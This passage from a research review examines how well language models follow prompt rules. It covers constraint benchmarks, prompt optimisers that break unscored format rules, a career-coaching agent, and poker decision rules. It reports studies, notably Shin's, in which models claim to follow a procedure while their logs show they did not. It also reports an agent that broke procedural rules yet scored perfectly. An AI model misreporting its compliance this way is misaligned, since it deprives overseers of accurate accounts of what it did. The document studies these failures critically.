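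Strong models did much worse when there was no outline and every constraint applied to the whole document. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71, and no model exceeded 0.85. Nearly all the models also scored lower without an outline when Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, so the number of constraints does not explain the drop. Many rules in optimised prompts also apply to the whole answer. However, Goldstein and colleagues did not check that each task's constraints were compatible, so contradictions may account for part of the drop. For example, a document can have one section in capital letters and another in working Python code, but the same text cannot meet both constraints.

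### Constraints that arrive during a conversation

Models often fail to follow even a single constraint in ComplexIF, the November benchmark by Xu and colleagues. Each of its 1,245 tasks with checkable constraints is a conversation with four to ten user messages, which introduce one to three constraints from IFBench. The earlier replies are fixed, and the model writes only the last, which must satisfy everything the user has asked for so far.

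The 14 models met 37.5% of individual constraints on average. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of tasks. Meeting many of the constraints takes exact control over wording. Under one constraint, the last word of each sentence must also be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 failed it by ending a sentence with "sea" and starting the next with "Sea-light".

Joint success averaged 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, while adherence to individual constraints did not fall. Vasileva's curve predicts that individual adherence would fall by about 11 points over the same range. The two results may be compatible, because Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in at least one of eight attempts. A task with three difficult constraints is less likely to pass this filter than a task with one, so the remaining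 three-constraint tasks probably have easier constraints, which would hide a decline.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's success on one constraint is independent of its success on the others. If it were, a model that meets each constraint with probability $p$ would meet all $k$ of them with probability $p^k$. The measured rate was higher than this by about three percentage points with two constraints and six with three. They attribute the difference to some tasks making every constraint harder to meet, so that failures tend to occur together.

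A second set of tasks used requirements such as a tone or an audience, and language models had to judge compliance with most of them. The 14 models tested met 90.6% of these requirements, but the rate at which they met every requirement in a task still fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three requirements to 28.3% for tasks with 15 to 20.

### What makes added rules fail

Vasileva's main explanation is that some rules require a model to keep track of something throughout the answer, while others need only one decision. The models always produced the right number of sentences when that was the only constraint, but did so in only 54% of cases across all numbers of constraints. Adding constraints had much less effect on whether they avoided a particular word, which they did in 98% of cases when it was the only constraint and 87% when there were eight or more.

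To test the idea across all 36 types, Vasileva gave each answer partial credit as well as a pass or fail. For example, a 48-word text fails a 50-word target but scores about 0.96. Vasileva takes a large gap between partial credit and pass rate as a sign that the model understood the rule but lost track of it. Success tended to decline faster on constraints with larger gaps (a rank correlation of magnitude 0.58). This evidence is indirect, because the gap also depends on how much partial credit each type of constraint allows. One exception is the rule against using a particular letter. The model has to follow it throughout the text, yet success hardly changed, from 47% when it was the only constraint to 45% with eight or more. Vasileva notes that most violations occurred in the first fifth of the answer, so models seem to break this rule early or not at all.

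A rule's position in the list made little difference. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt, and their position never explained more than 0.5% of the variation in success. Xu and colleagues also found that models met constraints from the first message as often as more recent ones. Vasileva cites a 2025 study in which the order of constraints changed performance by up to 25%. These findings could both be right, because some orders of a whole set may work better than others even if rules near the top have no general advantage.

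Adherence can depend on whether the rules are in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or in the user's message. Eliav compared the two placements with 160 rules, measuring the share of rules followed because no essay followed them all. Moving the rules to the user's message raised adherence by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Developers therefore have to test placement on the model they plan to use, and test again if they switch models.

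Layout had no consistent effect either. Headings and bullet points in Markdown, a simple formatting language, gave no reliable advantage over plain text, and Qwen 35B followed 4.8 points more of the 160 rules in plain text. The only large effect was in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which, with 40 rules, followed 18.1 points fewer when they were written as a paragraph than when they were in plain lines. Many of its failed answers contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules.

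The effect of prompt length is harder to assess, since every added rule also makes the prompt longer. Neither Vasileva nor Eliav separated the two effects. In ComplexIF, however, longer conversations added text without adding constraints, and Xu and colleagues found no loss of adherence between four and ten user messages. In Eliav's test of how well models find facts in long documents, accuracy stayed near 100% up to about 64,000 tokens, far more than a page of rules. Length alone is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of lower adherence in most optimised prompts. It may still do some harm, since neutral padding made Qwen3-32B worse at mathematics in the experiment by Qi and colleagues.

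Adherence can fall even when rules do not contradict one another. Vasileva's program rejected combinations that it detected as impossible to satisfy, but the share of answers that met every constraint still fell sharply. Vasileva also argues that constraints do not interfere with one another. If meeting one constraint often meant failing another, their results would be negatively correlated, and only one of 601 pairs had a correlation below −0.05. This is good evidence against such trade-offs between particular pairs. But the correlation cannot detect a constraint that makes all the others less likely to be met in every answer. Detecting that would require comparing adherence to a rule with and without the other constraint present. Average adherence fell from about 71% with one constraint to 41% with eight, which suggests that constraints do interfere in this more general way.

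## When an optimised prompt breaks its own format rule

A long list of rules is one reason a target model breaks a rule. Another is that an optimiser can raise the task score through a change that makes the model break a rule the score does not measure. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, by Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim (October 2026), tested how often this happens. With optimised prompts, a model began to reason aloud before answering, against an instruction that was still in the prompt. The first results had suggested that these prompts made the model cite its sources badly.

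### Counting broken requirements

Han and Kim ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 writing the new prompts. They preregistered the study by fixing the hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs, but they recorded these in their own repository rather than with an outside registry.

They used three tasks. HotpotQA asks questions whose answers draw on several paragraphs, SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a passage, and IFEval tests instruction following. For the two question-answering tasks, the starting prompt described the task briefly and then set these requirements:

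- **Format:** respond with a single JSON object and nothing else. (JSON is a text format with named fields inside curly brackets, which programs can read.)
- **Citation** (HotpotQA only): list the titles of the paragraphs that support the answer, using only titles that appear in the input.
- **Abstention:** answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the input does not contain enough information.
- **Length:** keep the answer to at most 20 words.

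The optimisers could rewrite all of this, but the only score they received was exact match, the share of answerable questions where the model's answer matched the reference answer. A program checked the four requirements separately. The HotpotQA test set had 450 questions. Han and Kim removed the supporting paragraphs from 150 of them, so the correct response to those was to abstain.

Like Mitra and Mahmud, they compared each test item before and after optimisation. A new violation is an item on which the output met a requirement under the starting prompt and breaks it under the optimised prompt. A repair is the reverse. With $V$ new violations and $R$ repairs among $n$ test items,

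$$\text{net regression} = \frac{V-R}{n}$$

If an optimised prompt caused 100 new citation violations on the 450 questions and repaired 10, its net regression would be 20 percentage points. Running the starting prompt twice produced new violations on at most 0.7% of items, so chance explains very little of the results below.

### From bad citations to unfinished answers

Han and Kim limited each answer on the question-answering tasks to 200 tokens during the search and in the final test. After seeing the results, they retested the same HotpotQA prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens and changed nothing else. The table averages three runs per optimiser.

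| HotpotQA | Token limit | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 0.193 | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
| | 1,024 | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| Net regression in citation (points) | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Correct abstention (% of unanswerable questions) | 200 | 89.3 | 32.7 | 22.2 | 58.0 |
| | 1,024 | 89.3 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 87.8 |
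| Outputs with no JSON object (%) | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| | 1,024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the 200-token limit, exact match at least doubled under every optimiser, while citation violations rose by a net 10.7 to 41.6 points. By the preregistered criterion, all three optimisers had reduced compliance with requirements that the score did not measure. From these figures alone, a reader would conclude that the model had become more accurate but stopped citing properly and started answering questions it should have declined.

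Han and Kim doubted this reading because violations of the citation, abstention and length requirements rose and fell together from run to run, which suggested a common cause. One such cause was their counting rule, under which the program marked every content requirement as broken when it found no JSON object in an output. A single missing object could therefore count as a bad citation, a failure to abstain and an overlong answer.

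Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 came from outputs that contained no object, only reasoning that restated the question and worked through the paragraphs. Across all conditions of the study, 1,629 answers to the two question-answering tasks had no readable object, and every one of them was cut off at exactly 200 tokens, before the model reached the answer.

The second test, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, confirmed this. Every response ended normally and contained an object, the rise in content violations disappeared, and exact match rose further for all three optimisers. MIPROv2 went from weakest to strongest, so a developer who had compared the optimisers under the short limit would have picked the wrong one for an application that allows longer answers. Han and Kim had not planned this analysis and ran no significance tests on it, but because only the limit changed, it is good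 evidence that the short limit caused the problems.

A token limit can distort a score just as badly without an optimiser. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports a test of the open model Qwen3-8B on school arithmetic problems, using the same prompts with different token limits. The model scored 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off 59% of its answers, and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024.

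The large regressions occurred only on HotpotQA. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 0.350 to between 0.720 and 0.780, no objects were missing, and the model broke the abstention rule slightly less often. On IFEval, the starting prompt already scored 0.908, and optimisation changed almost nothing. The study covers only one target model because Han and Kim did not run a replication they had planned with an open-weight model. Each search could call the target at most 500 times and tried between one and ten distinct prompts, far fewer than in the papers that introduced these optimisers, so a larger search might find different prompts.

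### The rule was still in the prompt

The optimisers almost never deleted a requirement when they rewrote a prompt. A key phrase from the requirement survived in 61 of 63 cases (a case is one requirement in one optimised prompt). Violations increased in 27 of those 61 cases, so keeping a rule in the prompt did not ensure that the model followed it.

Even with the larger limit, the model wrote reasoning before the JSON object in 38.9% of outputs under GEPA's prompts, 62.2% under MIPROv2's and 25.7% under TextGrad's, compared with 2.7% under the starting prompt. All of these outputs break the instruction to return an object "and nothing else".

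Under the starting prompt, 90.4% of HotpotQA outputs also failed the strict format check, mostly because the model wrapped the object in a code fence, the pair of marker lines that set off computer code in a chat window. This seriously limits the study, because when nearly every output already breaks a rule, hardly any new violations are possible. By the preregistered measure, the format improved under all three optimisers, but the kind of violation got worse. A code fence adds only a few tokens and can be removed with one line of code, whereas reasoning can run to hundreds of tokens. The longest tenth of outputs were at least 85 tokens long under the starting prompt and at least 355 under MIPROv2's prompts. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models, also checks for code fences and introductory prose separately.

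The model may not have simply ignored the rule. Han and Kim searched for a fixed phrase, which would still be there if the optimiser had weakened the sentence around it or added a request to work through the evidence first. Such a request would have given the model two instructions that it could not both follow, much as when Ma and colleagues told models to say "Alright" in an answer that had to be a bare object.

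### Strict and lenient extraction

The study's format check required the whole output to be a valid JSON object with the right fields. To score exact match, however, the program took the first JSON object in the output and ignored any text around it.

Lenient extraction makes reasoning aloud free of charge as long as the answer fits within the limit. Suppose a prompt that elicits reasoning gets a share $a$ of questions right when the model finishes its answer, and the model finishes a share $q$ of the time. An optimiser comparing exact match will prefer this prompt to a starting prompt with score $a_0$ whenever

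$$q\,a > a_0$$

The starting prompt scored 0.193. Under MIPROv2's prompts, 47% of outputs contained no answer, so $q$ was about 0.53. Such a prompt would still outscore the starting prompt if more than about 36% of its finished answers were right. The optimisers searched under the 200-token limit, so every unfinished answer lowered a prompt's score, but the gain on finished answers outweighed this loss.

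With GEPA's prompts and the 200-token limit, 19.2% of outputs passed the strict check, 27.5% contained no object, and the remaining 53% contained an object that the lenient method could read but a strict program would reject. An application that accepts only the bare object would have failed on about four outputs in five, even though the optimiser's exact-match score had nearly tripled.

Developers cannot solve this just by choosing the strict method, because it can reject correct answers. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a strict parser rejected 58.3% of one model's outputs, though nearly all of them contained a valid label followed by an explanation. A relaxed parser rejected 1.9%, and measured accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.2%. On one group of inputs, however, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.5%, because many of the answers the strict parser had filtered out were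 wrong.

Lenient methods also give different scores. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of arithmetic answers. Accuracy was 90.4% when the rule took the last number in the response, 87.9% when it took the number after a required marker, and 54.6% when it searched for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign. The third rule scored lowest because it often picked up an intermediate result. An optimiser using that rule would reward prompts for how the model lays out its working.

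An extraction rule can't recover an answer that the model never wrote. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) reports that tight output limits left about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models unusable. It also reports that letting the models finish and then extracting the answer in a separate step made at least 96% usable. Han and Kim recommend reporting the shares of unreadable and unfinished outputs next to the task score. Both shares are easy to record during a search, and either would have revealed the problem on HotpotQA immediately.

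### Making the score count violations

Han and Kim also tried two simple methods, which they call gates, for making the optimisers respect the unscored requirements. They decided in advance that a gate had to remove at least half of the new violations without lowering exact match by more than one point. Neither gate met this standard on the question-answering tasks.

The selection gate filtered the search's results without changing the search itself. It tested the three best prompts from each run on validation questions and rejected any with a net regression above zero on any requirement. If none passed, it returned the starting prompt. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimised candidates, which erased the whole gain in accuracy. The rule was so strict that one changed item could decide the outcome, and in three runs the starting prompt itself failed when Han and Kim tested it against its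 own earlier results. But the gate only checked that a prompt was no worse than the starting one, so a prompt that broke the format rule nine times out of ten could still have passed on format.

The in-loop gate changed the score during the search. Any output that broke a requirement scored zero, and the optimiser received a description of the violation as feedback. The results on HotpotQA, with the 200-token limit, were:

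| | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly valid JSON without the gate (%) | 19.2 | 32.7 | 63.6 |
| Strictly valid JSON with the gate (%) | 73.7 | 9.5 | 78.4 |
| Exact match without the gate | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
| Exact match with the gate | 0.474 | 0.186 | 0.377 |

GEPA's prompts became almost four times as likely to produce valid output, but exact match fell by six points. TextGrad improved format less, and its exact match fell by 14 points. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt every time, even though that prompt scored only about 0.05 under the new score because the model nearly always added a code fence. Han and Kim did not establish why none of MIPROv2's alternatives replaced it.

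Adherence and task score can therefore conflict, even with the longer token limit. With 1,024 tokens, GEPA's gated prompts scored 0.549 and its ungated prompts 0.622. The gated prompts also led the model to reason before the object less often, in 25.7% of outputs instead of 38.9%. Obeying the format rule may therefore have reduced useful reasoning, but the gate also penalised other violations and changed the whole course of a short search, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The conflict is also not inevitable, since one TextGrad run removed over 90% of the new violations and scored 1.7 points higher than without the gate. It missed the preregistered standard only because its margin of error included a loss of up to 1.3 points.

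A developer can also state how much of each violation is acceptable. *CAPO* (2026) writes the problem as

$$\max_{p}\; R(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(p)\le \tau_i \ \text{ for every requirement } i$$

where $R(p)$ is the average task score of prompt $p$, $C_i(p)$ is the average cost of violating requirement $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the highest cost that the developer will accept. A team whose program can repair a few bad outputs might set the limit for format at 2% and search for the most accurate prompt within it. The limit applies to the prompt's own violations and not to the change from the starting prompt, so a bad starting prompt does not lower the standard.

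### Do format rules harm reasoning?

If format rules make models reason worse, that would help explain the conflict on HotpotQA. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that they do, based on tests of models that are now obsolete. Scores on several reasoning tasks fell when a model had to answer in a structured format, and stricter formats generally lowered them more. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in its JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response, so the reasoning came too late to help.

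Unreadable output is a simpler explanation for some of the losses. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on arithmetic problems dropped from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified the JSON fields, but 60% of its JSON answers on the same test were unreadable, which could account for most of the drop. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors do not explain the gap between formats in general, and they are right about GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose outputs almost always parsed.

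Newer results vary with the model. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models for answers in four formats on mathematics, science and logic problems, without forcing the output to comply. All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the target model in Han and Kim's study, gained 1.2 points. The open-weight models tended to write less when they were asked to use a format, by a median of 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often where response length changed most.

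The effect of requiring a format also depends on how hard the task is. When asked for JSON, Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points on competition mathematics in Lee and colleagues' tests but gained 4.2 on school arithmetic in Verma's. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found the same pattern across four models, with little effect on easy problems and large losses for some models on hard ones.

Researchers agree less about software that forces the output into a format. Verma found that enforcement lowered one older model's score by 25 points. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *Constrained Decoding* that it did no harm when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. They attribute the losses to differences in what the prompt asks for.

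Claude Haiku 4.5 handles JSON without loss, yet it did much better on HotpotQA when it broke the JSON rule, probably because that rule left no room for reasoning. Lee and colleagues' formats had a field for reasoning before the answer, but Han and Kim's requirements mention only an answer and its citations. Fan tested this difference directly on hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o scored 17% when the JSON object could hold only an answer and 59% when it also had one field for reasoning.

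Claude Haiku 4.5 fits this explanation less well, because it scored about 90% with either object in Fan's test. But Fan's scoring used the last number in the response when it could not parse the object, so the model might have reasoned outside the object without losing marks.

If the JSON began with a reasoning field, a model could work through the problem and still return only JSON. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a system for logical inference used such fields and matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of ordinary step-by-step answers. Only 34 of its 4,085 responses had to be retried because of formatting. Han and Kim did not try this on HotpotQA, where it might have removed most of the conflict between the format rule and the score. The model would still have needed a longer token limit. When Fan had Claude Haiku 4.5 fill in a JSON object with many fields, a limit of 2,048 tokens cut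 off 49% of its answers, and accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens increased accuracy to 84.0%.

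## Instructions about procedure and manner

Prompts meant to shape a model's character usually contain rules about manner, such as being warm without flattering the user. IFEval leaves these rules out because they have no simple test. Rules about procedure can be hard to check from the output alone. If a prompt tells an agent to open every file before summarising them, the summary may not show whether it did, but a log of its actions will.

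People wrote all the prompts discussed below without using an optimiser. Optimised prompts should fail in the same ways, because the target model processes a given text the same way however it was produced. The failure rates may differ, because an optimiser tries many wordings and can drop those that the model ignores. It can do this only if the score it optimises measures the behaviour that the instruction is about.

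### A career agent under two prompts

In 2025, a research team ran a randomised trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked to an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, and others answered nearly the same questions in an online form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who talked to the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) examines all 17,930 turns of the conversations to see whether the agent followed its system prompt.

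Nepal and colleagues coded each of the agent's turns for nine moves. One move, validation, covers praise, approval and reassurance, including a brief "Great" at the start of a reply. Another, challenge, means raising a doubt or counterpoint that the participant had not mentioned. Two people first coded the same 100 agent turns independently. The researchers then tested four language models on the turns where both people agreed. They chose two models that matched the human labels about as well as, or better than, the two people had matched each other, and used them to label every turn.

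The trial team had rewritten the prompt between the two studies, so the same model ran the same activities under different rules:

| Behaviour | Rule in Study 1 | Result | Rule in Study 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply of at most two sentences | avoid long responses | 24% | one or two sentences | 72% |
| Scripted ending carried out | required | 97% | required | 98% |
| Several questions in one turn | ask only one at a time | 39% | none | 42% |
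| Advice | offer suggestions | 20% | none | 8% |
| Validation | do not overdo praise | 84% | do not validate automatically | 52% |
| Challenge | none | 1.1% | ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% |

The first two rows give shares of replies and of sessions, and the others give shares of the agent's turns. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that could be checked from its output, and no rules about manner. In their clearest case, the agent almost never challenged participants, whether or not the prompt asked it to, and more than half of the participants in Study 2 were never challenged during the whole programme.

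However, the participants changed along with the prompt. Study 1 recruited students from one metropolitan area, and Study 2 recruited a national online sample, so the prompt may not explain the differences between the columns. The second group may also have given the agent fewer openings for a challenge, which would have hidden a small effect of the instruction.

The result for validation is less clear than the percentage suggests. The Study 2 prompt told the agent not to "automatically validate everything the user says", and the agent validated only half of its users' messages, not all of them. About 40% of the validations were also brief markers such as "Great", so the agent gave real praise in roughly a third of its turns. Its validation was still close to automatic, because it depended so little on what participants said. The agent validated between 48% and 57% of the time whether they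 were exploring options, describing a problem, revising a plan or typing fewer than ten words. The rate reached 67% only after they committed to something.

The rule may still have had some effect, since validation fell from 84% to 52% when the wording became firmer. Neither study ran the agent without a rule on praise, so its default rate is unknown. It is therefore too strong to say that the agent did not follow the rule, though it clearly did not behave as its designers wanted.

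### How rare was challenge?

The two human coders agreed less on challenge than on any other code. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.34 for challenge and between 0.65 and 0.90 for the other eight codes for the agent's turns. It tends to be low for rare behaviour, because two coders who almost never mark something will agree on most turns by chance. Nepal and colleagues therefore also give a version adjusted for rarity, which was 0.86 and implies that the coders agreed on 93 of the 100 turns.

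Those two figures imply that there was little evidence. With $P_o = 0.93$ and $\kappa = 0.34$, chance agreement must have been about 0.89, so each coder must have marked five or six turns on average, with only about two turns marked by both. Claude Sonnet 5, which coded challenge in the full set of conversations, agreed well with the human answers ($\kappa = 0.85$), but those answers included very few challenges. The three other candidate models scored between 0.20 and 0.39.

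The human coders also marked challenge several times as often as Claude Sonnet 5, whose rate was 1.2%. If challenge is defined more loosely, the true rate might be a few per cent, which is still rare.

The coding category may also be narrower than the instruction. The prompt called for "gently challenging follow-up questions", and its writers might have been satisfied with a probing question such as "Why does that matter to you?" The coders would have counted this as an open question because it raises no new doubt. The same prompt also required the agent to convey understanding and support, keep to the provided questions in order, and avoid lingering on a topic. Some challenges could be missing because of how GPT-4o balanced these competing demands.

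### Checkable rules that failed

Several easily checked rules were also broken, as Nepal and colleagues acknowledge. Study 1's prompt told the agent to ask one question at a time, but 39% of its turns contained more than one, about the same as in Study 2, which had no such rule. The Study 1 prompt also required at least fifteen responses from the participant, but only 7% of sessions reached that number. Even the two-sentence cap was followed less often as a session went on, with 82% of replies keeping to it early on but only 62% after the fifteenth turn.

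The task partly explains this. One activity asked participants for three concrete steps with four details each, and the agent often asked several questions at once to collect them. The cap and the scripted ending were easier to combine with the rest of the task.

A checkable rule is useful because it is easy to notice when a model breaks it. Nepal and colleagues suggest replacing "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one affirming clause per reply, and none in a reply that asks for a decision. They have not tested whether a model would follow the new version.

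Following a rule can also do harm. The script required the agent to get a decision from the participant at each stage, and the agent usually asked again when someone hesitated. Participants who were asked more often had more doubt about their careers at the end of the study, even after adjustment for their initial doubt. Of 32 such associations, only this one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The agent asked hesitant people more often, so the pressure may not have caused the doubt. The amount of praise, which the prompt had tried to limit, predicted none of the outcomes.

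### Procedures leave a record

An agent can get the right result while breaking its prompt's rules about procedure and manner. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a customer-service agent, running on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that had to find and cancel two duplicate flight bookings. It cancelled the right ones, and the benchmark gave it a perfect score of 1.0. But its instructions prohibited writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call (a request to outside software), and it did so four times. It also told the customer that the itinerary "now makes more sense", despite a ban on subjective comments.

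The benchmark's score would have given an optimiser no sign that anything needed fixing. Sharma and colleagues found the breaches with AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from a prompt and then compares them with the record of the agent's actions. It extracted 104 rules about output and workflow from this agent's instructions, and the number of rules may explain some of the breaches. AgentPex also marked the agent down for not checking the bookings again after cancelling them. But that step came from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task, so skipping it was not clearly disobedience.

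With a record of tool calls, a program can check many procedural rules without a language model's judgement. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write such rules in a formal logic. For example,

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite})$$

means that every search must eventually be followed by a citation ($\mathsf{G}$ stands for "always" and $\mathsf{F}$ for "eventually"). They tested seven recent open-weight models on workflows with 2 to 50 required tool calls. All seven did worst on the overall order of the calls. The measure itself may contribute to this, because one misplaced call can break a rule about the whole sequence while the agent still picks the right tools and uses each the right number of times.

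### Promising to follow a process

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what models promised with what they did. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files, some with planted errors. They could read the files one at a time or pass them all to a batch tool. Shin wanted them to read the files one at a time, and the main measure was the share of files that a model read this way.

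Two further measures apply to whole sessions. The verbal compliance rate (VCR) is the share of sessions in which the model's text claims that it follows the procedure. The actual compliance rate (ACR) is the share in which the log shows that it did. The compliance gap is the difference:

$$\text{CG} = \text{VCR} - \text{ACR}$$

Each model did the task ten times under each of four framings. Shin describes these as "None" (check these files), "Authority" (as a senior auditor), "Urgency" (deadline tomorrow) and "Override" (do not batch read). The percentages of files read individually were:

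| Model | None | Override | Urgency | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 |

Shin emphasises the first column. In all 60 sessions without a special framing, the models read no files individually. Claude Sonnet 4 said every time that it would follow the procedure but never did, a gap of 100 percentage points between stated and actual compliance.

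A uniform zero across six models is suspicious, and the set-up may have produced it. A model told to "Check these files" can use a batch tool without disobeying the instruction. Shin describes the task elsewhere as "read each file individually", but does not make clear whether the models saw that sentence under the None framing. The Urgency results add to the doubt, because a deadline should make the batch tool more attractive, yet three models went from reading no files individually to reading all of them. This would be easier to understand if the framings other than None also stated the procedure more explicitly.

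However, across the six models, at least 90% of the None sessions contained a verbal claim of compliance, which suggests that there was a procedure to agree to. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the scoring counted a vague reply such as "I'll check each of these files" as a claim of compliance.

The Override column is a better guide to obedience because the instruction in that condition is unmistakable. Given that instruction, four of the six models read at least 90% of the files individually, while Llama read 10% and GPT-4o read none. These results still show a serious failure, but only in some models.

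In Shin's other tasks, models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of cases when asked to, but followed an instruction to find and mask personal data before analysing it in only 4%. The masking task had no batch tool, so that shortcut cannot explain the failure. Shin's explanation is that training rewards detailed, helpful text and gives no credit for doing steps in order. This is plausible, but Shin did not measure what these models' training had rewarded. Masking is also the harder task, because it requires three steps in the right order, whereas a reason can accompany each decision.

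Shin offers a theorem to show that the gap is inevitable when training rewards only text. Under such training, two models that write the same text receive the same reward whatever they do, so a model that keeps its promise is rewarded as much as one that breaks it. Equal rewards alone do not imply a gap, so the proof has to assume that models favour shortcuts. As Shin notes, the theorem also does not cover training that rewards the actions themselves.

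People who see only the text are poor judges of whether a model followed a procedure. Nine raters read the text of 29 sessions without the logs, and their majority verdict was wrong on all 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would have got about five of these right, so the raters seem to have been too distrustful, and not only short of information. Language models did somewhat better, judging 40–53% of all the sessions correctly on average. A reflection step that is given only a target model's answers lacks the same information.

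### A decision rule at the poker table

Models usually carry out a decision they have just stated. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em and write a line such as "DECISION: call" before acting. The action contradicted this line in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead inferred Haiku's decision from phrases in its reasoning, the apparent rate was 26.4%, mostly because this method mistook options the model had considered and rejected for its decision. The difference from Shin's results is not surprising, since making a stated move takes much less work than reading 50 files as promised.

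Wang also tested whether models follow a decision rule in their prompt. The rule compares two numbers. Equity is the share of the pot that a hand would win on average. Pot odds are the cost of calling, $c$, as a share of the pot $P$ after the call:

$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{c}{P+c}$$

Wang's reference rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, call if it is above them by less than 0.05, and raise otherwise. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed this rule in 54.6% of decisions when its prompt included a decision rule and 53.1% when its prompt was minimal. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worse with the rule in its prompt (49.3% against 55.9%). DeepSeek-Reasoner did better (59.9% against 54.7%), but the differences between its prompts were not statistically significant. Wang concludes that putting a rule in the prompt does not reliably make models follow it more often.

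This comparison is flawed because Wang scored the models by a different rule from the one in the prompt. The prompt's rule was to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, so a model that called with a strong hand followed the prompt, but the scoring counted the call as an error. The prompt also required JSON-only output, so Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could not write out the equity and pot odds before answering, whereas DeepSeek-Reasoner could do so in its separate reasoning field.

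In a second, more informative experiment, Wang put the exact scoring rule in the prompt and asked the model to write down its estimate of equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the reference in 62.1% of decisions. Among the errors that Wang could classify, 37.8% had an equity estimate off by more than 0.15, and 28.8% were borderline cases. In the remaining 33.4%, the model had reasonable numbers and the correct rule but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

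In one such case, the model estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule that it should raise if its equity was above 0.217, but then called because the hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents. Of the 218 errors of this kind, 99.5% were too cautious, whereas a model that could not compare two numbers would have erred in both directions.

The caution may have been sound strategy. When there is no bet to call, the pot odds are zero, and Wang's rule requires a raise with any hand whose equity is above 5%. The prompt also told the model to win chips by making profitable decisions, a goal that could reasonably be read as sometimes conflicting with such a crude rule. When Wang added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, even with a weak-looking hand, these errors fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of all decisions, and adherence rose from 60.6%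 to 68.8%.

### Four causes of failure

A target model can break a rule for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different change to the prompt or the system.

**The model does not register the rule.** The instruction is in the prompt but has no influence when it applies. In one of Shin's experiments, compliance with an instruction was 26% when it appeared in a tool's description and 65% when Shin repeated it in several places. A single mid-session correction also restored compliance in all 30 cases. Both results are consistent with the model having overlooked the rule, but a reminder could also work by making a known rule seem more important. Asking the model to restate the rule tests this more directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 restated the poker rule correctly and then broke it, so in those cases it had not overlooked the rule.

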